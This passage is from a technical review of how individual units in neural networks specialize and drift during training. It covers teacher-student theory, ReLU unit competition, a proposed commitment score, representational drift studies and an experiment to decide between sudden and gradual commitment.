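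The two branches are connected, though. Ahr and colleagues trained student networks with ten erf units by stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of examples, five per weight. Training stalled on plateaus, and at moderate learning rates the errors there matched those of the specialized or unspecialized states in the equilibrium theory. The theory could therefore predict the error on a plateau, but not how long the plateau lasted.

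### A race between units without a teacher

A convolutional network trained on labelled photographs has no teacher network whose hidden units it could match. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) analysed a case closer to image classification, a network with one layer of ReLU units that divides images into two classes. Training changes both the incoming and the outgoing weights of each unit.

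The analysis describes three processes. In alignment, a unit's incoming weights turn towards a target direction. Early in training, the target for a unit that supports the first class is roughly

$$m=\sum_{\text{class 1}}x\;-\sum_{\text{class 2}}x$$

where the sums include only the images $x$ that activate the unit. Two units with similar initial weights respond to similar images, so they have similar targets and become more alike as they turn. Units that start far apart may have different targets.

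In unlocking, a unit that comes close to its target begins to grow in strength. Pinson measures strength by $a$, the length of the incoming weight vector times the length of the outgoing one. While the error is still high, it grows approximately as

$$a(t)=a(0)\,e^{\,c\,t\cos\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the incoming weights and the target, and $c$ depends on the learning rate and the images. Suppose two units start at the same strength, one 20 degrees from a shared target and the other 60 degrees from it. If the angles stay fixed, the closer unit has become 100 times stronger by the time the other has become only about 12 times stronger. In practice both units keep turning towards the target, which reduces the gap.

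Slower units in the race do not catch up because the strongest units reduce the error on the images that activate the group. That error drives the growth of every unit in the group, so as it shrinks, they all slow down together and those that are behind remain weak. The two pathways in Kleinman and colleagues' linear networks competed in much the same way.

Pinson's units start in different random directions and gather into groups without first passing through a common, unspecialized state, as all of Saad and Solla's units do before they separate. In both accounts, training amplifies small initial advantages exponentially.

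Pinson tested the theory on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. One class consisted of airplanes and cats, the other of cars and birds. The network had 250 hidden units and received each image as a list of 1,024 pixel values, with no convolution. These were the three settings:

| Training images | Starting weights | Plateau in the loss | Link between early alignment and final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
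| 200 | very small | relatively long | very clear |
| 200 | spread of 0.01 | none | still strong |
| 2,000 | spread of 0.01 | not reported | still present |

With very small starting weights, the angle between a unit and its target largely predicted the unit's final strength even before training. By step 500, before the loss had fallen, the prediction was very good. Many units had also become duplicates. Pinson merged those that pointed in almost exactly the same direction, which left 150 units and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

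With larger starting weights, the exponential growth was less clear, and merging units changed the loss. Pinson calls a spread of 0.01 conventional, but a common rule for ReLU layers would give about 0.044 for 1,024 inputs, and the race could be weaker still at that scale. The experiment predicts how strong a unit becomes, not what it responds to, and a unit that wins the race early could still change its role later.

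Pinson's theory allows units that have fallen behind to catch up, because the target directions can move during training. Early on, these directions depend mainly on the average image in each class. As the loss falls, finer differences between the images begin to matter. The targets stay where they are for simple data, but they will probably shift for photographs, and the units that had fallen behind may then be closer to the new targets.

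### Predictions for single units

Together, these theories make the following predictions about single units during training. They exclude the equilibrium results because those concern the amount of data rather than training time.

1. For a while, units have no separate roles, even though the error may already have fallen a long way. This prediction comes from models with a teacher. It holds for both erf and ReLU units, but trainable biases can almost remove this stage. Without a teacher, Pinson's units never pass through a common state.
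2. A unit's preference for its later role starts to grow long before it is large enough to notice. In narrow networks with a teacher, the growth is exponential for both erf and ReLU units. In wide ones it is faster than exponential, and how much faster depends on the activation function.
3. Units that start with smaller differences specialize later. In narrow networks with a teacher, the delay grows only with the logarithm of one over the initial difference. In wide ones, halving the initial overlap doubles the wait for tanh units and quadruples it for ReLU units.
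4. Small advantages at the start have lasting effects. With a teacher, they determine which unit takes which role. Without one, they help to determine which ReLU units become strong, although the effect is clearest when the starting weights are very small.
5. Units specialize at different times if some roles matter more than others. Saad and Solla found this for erf units with a teacher. Pinson's groups of ReLU units also develop at different speeds, so a teacher doesn't seem to be necessary.
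6. Spare ReLU units come to share a role, while spare erf units fall silent. This difference depends on the activation function. Straat and Biehl found it with a teacher, but the duplicates in Pinson's network suggest that ReLU units can share roles without one.
7. Once a unit has specialized, it keeps its role and only matches it more closely. This depends on having a teacher, because the teacher's units never change. Without one, the target directions can move as training continues, and a unit's role may drift with them.

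## Whether units commit suddenly or drift

According to the theory of two-layer networks, a unit that has specialized keeps its role. In convolutional networks, some units keep a role for most of training and others change theirs late, but published checkpoints are too far apart to show how quickly any single unit took its role. Most plausibly, units acquire rough roles early and then keep changing slowly, at a speed that depends on the learning rate and the noise in training.

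### A definition of commitment

A unit has committed once its role no longer changes by more than a stated amount. Measuring this requires describing the role at every checkpoint, for example with a profile, which lists the unit's mean responses to many categories of image. The categories could be classes or visual concepts for a deep channel, and gratings at different angles for a first-layer channel. Let $s_u(t)$ be the correlation between unit $u$'s profile at iteration $t$ and its profile at the end of training, with the two profiles computed from separate halves of the test images.

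This correlation needs two reference values. Even at the end of training it is below 1, because the two halves contain different images. Call that ceiling $c_u$. An untrained unit, on the other hand, can score above zero, because high-contrast images excite almost any filter. Correlating the final profile with those of units in an untrained network with another random seed, and averaging, gives a baseline $b_u$. The commitment score is then

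$$C_u(t)=\frac{s_u(t)-b_u}{c_u-b_u}$$

A score of 0 means that the unit is no more similar to its final state than an untrained unit is, and a score of 1 means that any difference from that state is within measurement error. With a correlation of 0.55, a baseline of 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.95, the score is 0.5. If the tolerance is 0.1, the unit commits at the first checkpoint from which its score stays at 0.9 or above.

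The ceiling on overlap can be well below 1. Wilam studied which neurons of a language model respond most to each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, taking the top 5% each time. Two sets of test prompts, drawn in the same way, picked out groups of neurons that overlapped by only 0.84 at the same checkpoint. An overlap of 0.84 between two checkpoints could therefore come from the choice of prompts alone, rather than from a change in 16% of the neurons.

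"Sudden" also needs a definition. Let a unit's rise time be the number of iterations its score takes to go from 0.1 to 0.9. We can judge it against the length of the run and against the time the network takes to learn. The ResNet-20 of Frankle and colleagues trained for about 62,500 iterations and made most of its gain in accuracy in a little over 2,000. A unit with a rise time of 200 iterations would be sudden by both standards. A rise time of 2,000 would be short compared with the run, at about 3% of its length, but the unit would be no faster than the network as a whole.

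### How measurements mislead

Smooth layer averages, such as the selectivity curves of a ResNet-50, are compatible with sudden changes in single channels. Suppose a layer has 256 units, and each switches from a score of 0 to a score of 1 in a single step, at a random time during the first 10,000 iterations. One unit would switch every 39 iterations on average, and the layer's average score would rise in an almost straight line, typically deviating by no more than about three percentage points.

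A cut-off can make gradual drift look like a sudden commitment. Suppose 256 units each have an overlap with their concept that rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.06 over 10,000 iterations. With Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, the number of detectors jumps from 0 to 256 at iteration 5,000, although each unit's overlap grew by only 0.0004 every 100 iterations. If the units drifted at different speeds, the total would rise more smoothly, but each unit would still appear to switch abruptly when it crossed the cut-off.

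Comparing a unit with its final state can also make drift look like commitment, because every unit resembles its final state by the end of training. If a unit's profile has many entries and wanders at random for the whole run, its correlation with its final value after $t$ of $T$ steps is about $\sqrt{t/T}$, which reaches 0.9 at 81% of the run. The unit would seem to commit at epoch 73 of a 90-epoch run, or at epoch 146 of a 180-epoch run.

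Wilam had a similar problem. Twelve of the 169 pieces of grammar seemed to settle near the end of training only because the last checkpoints were closer to the ones they were compared with. It is safer to measure change over a fixed number of iterations, at several points in training, and to continue the run past its usual end.

### An initial plateau

The theory predicts that units stay nearly interchangeable for a while. The closest match in a convolutional network is the ResNet-18 of Khan and colleagues. After one epoch, its last group of neurons clustered around the word "texture" on their map of meanings. In a second run with a fixed, very high learning rate, the neurons never spread out properly, and final accuracy was 3%. The average distance from a concept to the nearest neuron was 0.47 in this run and 0.38 in the normal one.

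This fits the idea that a network needs differentiated units to do well, but the high learning rate could have prevented both learning and differentiation. The early cluster may also consist of neurons with no clear role yet.

The ResNet-20 gained accuracy quickly early in training, with no stall in the sub-phases that Frankle and colleagues describe. This is evidence against a long plateau, but a short one could still have occurred within the first few hundred iterations. Saad and Solla's example also shows that fast early progress does not require specialized units.

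Average selectivity can't settle the question, because all the channels in a layer could be highly selective for the same class. A better test would be to correlate the profiles of different channels with each other at every checkpoint. If the theory is right, the average correlation should first rise, as the units learn what they have in common, and then fall as they specialize.

### S-shaped growth in each unit

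In the simplest S-shaped curve, a unit's score grows in proportion both to its current value and to the distance it still has to go:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=k\,C\,(1-C)$$

The score takes $4.4/k$ to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, whatever its starting value. It takes $4.7/k$ to reach 0.1 if it starts at 0.001 and $11.6/k$ if it starts at one millionth. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore takes up 48% of the total time to reach 0.9 in the first case and 27% in the second, and it looks more sudden in the second case only because the wait before it was longer.

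Recognizing this shape requires several checkpoints during the rise. For single neurons, Park and colleagues compared epochs 5, 21 and 207 of a VGG16, epochs 1, 11 and 121 of an InceptionV3, and epochs 1, 3 and 96 of a ConvNeXt. A straight line, an S-curve and a jump could all pass through three points. The AlexNet histories of Zhou and colleagues don't show the shape either, because they describe changes of label.

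The best support for this prediction comes from Pinson's one-layer ReLU networks, where single units grow exponentially. Those networks have no convolutions, and the prediction is untested in convolutional networks.

### A fall in loss when units differentiate

A network's error may reveal specialization only late. In the ReLU model of Afanah and Rosenow, the error depends on the degree of specialization $\Delta=R-S$ as

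$$\varepsilon=\frac14-\frac{\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}+\Delta\arcsin\Delta}{2\pi}$$

Without specialization the error is about 0.091. This is how much of it disappears as the units specialize:

| $R-S$ | Share of the unspecialized error removed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 78% |

Units can be half specialized while almost four fifths of the error remains. The formula describes equilibrium states, not a training run, but it suggests that the moment the loss falls is not a reliable sign of when units specialize.

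Pinson saw the same order of events during training. On an artificial task with four clusters of data, the loss fell in four steps, and just before each step one group of neurons finished turning towards its target direction.

Park and colleagues' VGG16 partly fits this. Its concepts became diverse well before it became accurate, so later improvements must have come from something other than a wider range of roles. Existing roles may have become sharper, or later layers may have used them better.

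Training accuracy can also rise while units change less. Park and colleagues trained a second VGG16 without dropout, and it overfitted. As its accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, its neurons moved an average of 0.000176 on the map, compared with 0.000290 in the normal network. This is evidence against a tight link between learning and changes of role, but the overfitted network's accuracy also rose faster, so its neurons had less time to drift.

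If hundreds of units in a large network differentiate at different times, their small effects on the loss add up to a smooth curve. A loss curve without visible steps is therefore not evidence against the theory.

### No return once specialized

Two neurons in the ResNet-18 of Khan and colleagues held their positions from epoch 10 to epoch 39, as the theory predicts. Sharma and colleagues' matching test also suggests that units don't usually exchange roles during a run. But two AlexNet units in Zhou and colleagues' study detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes.

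Those two units contradict the theory only if they had specialized in roads. The road label could have been a rough match for units that were still becoming vehicle detectors when the label changed.

Units do lose established roles when the task changes. As Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to recognize scenes, the number of different objects with a detector fell and then rose. This doesn't contradict the theory either, since new labels are in effect a new teacher.

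A neuron could have lost and regained its role unnoticed between checkpoints 29 epochs apart. In the language model that Wilam followed, neurons that left a top 5% group later returned 57% of the time, while matched neurons that were outside the group at the same moment later entered it 17% of the time. Sparse checkpoints would miss many such absences.

### One role per teacher unit

The theory's one-to-one match between student and teacher units cannot be tested directly in networks trained on photographs, because they have no teacher. A looser version of the idea is that the task has a limited number of roles for units to fill, however many units the network has.

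Some evidence supports that version. Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and found that its units detected many more concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number. They suggest that the network may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help with the task. Network Dissection also counts only concepts it has labels for, so the added units may have taken on roles it could not count.

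Many units share a label, such as the 37 airplane detectors in one network, so a role is not limited to one unit. Straat and Biehl's spare ReLU units also shared roles. The theory therefore predicts duplicates in a ReLU network with more units than it needs.

### The case for early commitment

Evidence from different layers and networks suggests that units develop rough roles early, which the rest of training refines. Lower layers look settled within a few epochs, Lu and colleagues' orientation map appears early and stays, and the VGG16 has most of its diversity by epoch 5. The InceptionV3 neuron that ended up detecting heads with a dark eye may have developed this way.

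When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 97% of the units either kept their concept or changed to one that looked somewhat like it. We would expect even less change while the task stays the same. This argument is weakened because some of the likeness could be due to chance, and a fully trained network may be more settled than one halfway through training.

It isn't always clear what counts as refinement. Park and colleagues describe a VGG16 neuron that changed from detecting orange circles to detecting hands. The change helped the network recognize bow ties in 92% of bow tie images, most of which show a person wearing one. Many people would call this a new role, although orange circles and hands may share a colour. A commitment score would at least replace that judgement with a number.

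The best evidence that units can remain stable after learning comes from *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022). Aitken, Garrett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until its accuracy was steady, then continued training it on two of the ten classes. When the only noise was the random choice of images for each batch, the responses in the layer before the class scores changed very little.

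### Drift without a change in performance

Neuroscientists have found that the set of neurons that responds to a familiar place or smell can change over days or weeks while the animal behaves as before, which they call representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines it for neural networks too, as a change in the responses to a task that does not revert to an average and leaves performance unchanged. By this definition, a unit whose responses only fluctuate around an average is not drifting.

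Drift is possible because different weights can give the same answers. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked this out for a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Its output is $WUx$, where $U$ holds the incoming weights of the hidden units and $W$ the outgoing ones. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

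$$WUx=(WQ)(Q^{-1}U)x$$

so one can mix the hidden units and correct for the mixing in the next layer. Weight decay leaves only rotations and reflections free. These make up a continuous set of equally good solutions.

Training on one random example at a time keeps pushing the weights slightly off this set. The gradient brings them back to it, but not to the same point, so they drift along the set and the hidden units change what they respond to. In the equations of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, a step along the set is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ times the current distance from the set, and the square of that distance is proportional to $\eta$. The mean squared movement per step is therefore proportional to $\eta^3$, so dividing a small learning rate by ten makes the mean squared movement a thousand times smaller.

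This matters for dating when units commit in ResNets, whose learning rate often drops tenfold at once. If drift in ResNets follows a similar rule, it would almost stop at the drop, and units would seem to commit together because the weight updates had become small.

The linear theory only partly applies to non-linear networks. With ReLUs, rotating the units generally changes the output, so networks can't drift along that exact symmetry, but they may still have many nearly equivalent solutions. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) describes a simulated non-linear network in which the response patterns of single units reorganized between 1.25 million and 5 million training steps.

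Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its responses during training. ResNets use batch normalization, so they might drift more than a plain AlexNet, but nobody appears to have made that comparison.

### Refinement and drift in the same run

Refinement and drift can also follow one another. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained networks with one layer of ReLU units to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor. They added random noise to the weight updates and continued training long after the loss had levelled off. Many units had come to respond to particular positions in the corridor, and these preferences went on changing. They describe three overlapping phases:

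| Phase | Loss | Share of active units | What units respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | falls | changes | changes |
| Directed drift | steady | falls | changes |
| Null drift | steady | steady | changes |

During directed drift, fewer units were active, but those that remained active became more informative about position. This apparent refinement happened because noise slowly moved the network towards solutions in which small changes to the weights do less harm.

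Ratzon and colleagues varied the task, activation function and training method across 1,151 simulations. In nearly all of them, the network converged quickly and then kept changing slowly at low loss. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent without noise were an exception and stopped changing once they converged. Two other common training methods, Adam and RMSprop, kept changing the units even without added noise.

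### Drift in convolutional networks

Noise also made a large difference in Aitken and colleagues' network. When they used dropout to silence a random half of the 84 units in the layer before the class scores, the average response to a class shifted by roughly as much as its own size, while accuracy stayed steady. Simple classifiers fitted to the responses at two different times pointed about 71 degrees apart (90 degrees would mean no relation), but the network's own outgoing weights turned by only 2.6 degrees over five epochs.

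The class scores hardly changed because the responses moved almost at right angles to these outgoing weights. Aitken and colleagues found that this needs no special coordination, since a random direction in a high-dimensional space is usually nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

It is less certain that these changes are drift in the strict sense. They were almost the same size whether the two measurements were a tenth of an epoch apart or much further apart. If a unit's profile were drifting freely, the change would grow with the time between measurements. The units may instead have fluctuated around fairly stable roles, with dropout constantly disturbing them.

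The overfitted VGG16 of Park and colleagues had no dropout, which might also help to explain why its neurons moved less. But when Aitken and colleagues moved dropout to an earlier layer, the drift they measured in the later layer fell sharply, so the effect seems to depend on where dropout adds noise. Training both VGG16s for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate would separate the effect of dropout from that of training time.

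Changes accumulate more clearly when a network learns new tasks. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained a ResNet-18 on a sequence of tasks made from ImageNet classes. They mixed in stored examples of earlier tasks, which kept accuracy on those tasks high. Responses to images from the first task still changed a little more with each new task, and later layers changed faster than early ones.

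Similarities between images, measured by CKA, were much more stable than responses to single images. A layer can therefore keep its overall organization while its units change, so stable CKA doesn't show that individual channels have committed.

Si and Qin also added a penalty that held the responses to the first task in place. The network still performed well on that task but became worse at learning new ones. Some of the change in responses may be part of learning, or the penalty may have restricted useful changes elsewhere. Either way, the experiment is better evidence about changing tasks than about one long run on the same images.

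### The closest record of continuing drift

Wilam has the most detailed evidence that neurons can keep changing during a single run, though in a language model. It covers training on two trillion tokens (pieces of text) at a constant learning rate, with checkpoints as close as 1,000 updates apart. Where grammar determines the next token, the loss had mostly stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the top 5% of neurons for each piece of grammar kept changing until the end.

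The change slowed down during training. After allowing for measurement noise, about 40% of a group changed over 20,000 to 30,000 updates soon after the loss levelled off, and 30% near the end. Early in training, the weights in the one layer Wilam measured moved 65% as far as a free random walk would have over that many updates. Late in training, they moved only 30% as far. They seem to have wandered within a region that gradually shrank.

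The changes also affected which neurons the model used. At the end of training, removing the current group raised the loss by 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did. Removing the group as it stood at the 4% mark raised it by only 0.14 nats more, too little to distinguish that group reliably from random neurons.

Wilam inserted artificial settling points into the data to check that the method could detect settling. It found about 99% of the abrupt ones and gave no false positives, but none of the 169 real series settled. This is strong evidence against early commitment in that model. It doesn't show that ResNet channels behave the same way, because a layer with a few hundred channels may have fewer interchangeable ways to do the same job, and a ResNet's learning rate usually falls during training. Change slowed for all 169 series when the language model's learning rate fell, but the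 training data changed at the same time.

### An experiment that would decide

No published study appears to have followed every channel of a convolutional network at closely spaced checkpoints, or measured a specialization order parameter such as $R-S$ in one. Storage isn't the obstacle, since a ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, or 1.1 megabytes, and saving it after each of 62,500 updates would take about 70 gigabytes.

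With such a record, one could compute $C_u(t)$ for every channel and measure each rise time directly. Inserting artificial switches and slow changes into the data, as Wilam did, would show which kinds of change the method can detect. The experiment would also need three variations:

1. Train one network with the usual falling learning rate and another with a constant one, on the same images in the same order. If channels settle only in the first network, the schedule is responsible.
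2. Continue both runs to twice their normal length and recompute the commitment dates. Zhou and colleagues already trained an AlexNet for ten times its usual 300,000 iterations, but they plot totals for the layer, not a history for every unit.
3. At many points in training, make two copies of the network and train them on differently ordered batches. Then compare each channel with the same-numbered channel in the other copy.

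The copies test whether a channel's role is already determined, which could happen before it is visible. If tiny early advantages decide the roles, as two-layer theory predicts, copies made before any clear selectivity has appeared should still end up with matching channels. The main possibilities would look like this:

| Measurement | Sudden commitment | Gradual commitment | Continuing drift |
|---|---|---|---|
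| Rise time of single channels | much shorter than the network's main gain in accuracy | similar or longer | depends on the length of the run |
| Commitment dates in a longer run | unchanged | unchanged | later |
| Late copies | channels match | channels match | channels move apart |

Different layers could give different answers, and so could different channels in the same layer.

A second version could test the theory more directly by training the network to imitate a teacher, a smaller convolutional network with fixed weights. The teacher's channels would be the known candidates for each student channel's role. The correlations between each student channel's responses and those of every teacher channel would replace the overlaps $R$ and $S$, and plotting them after every update would show whether the student channels pass through a common state before they separate. Repeating this with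 more student channels than teacher channels would show whether spare channels share roles, as they do in the two-layer ReLU networks.
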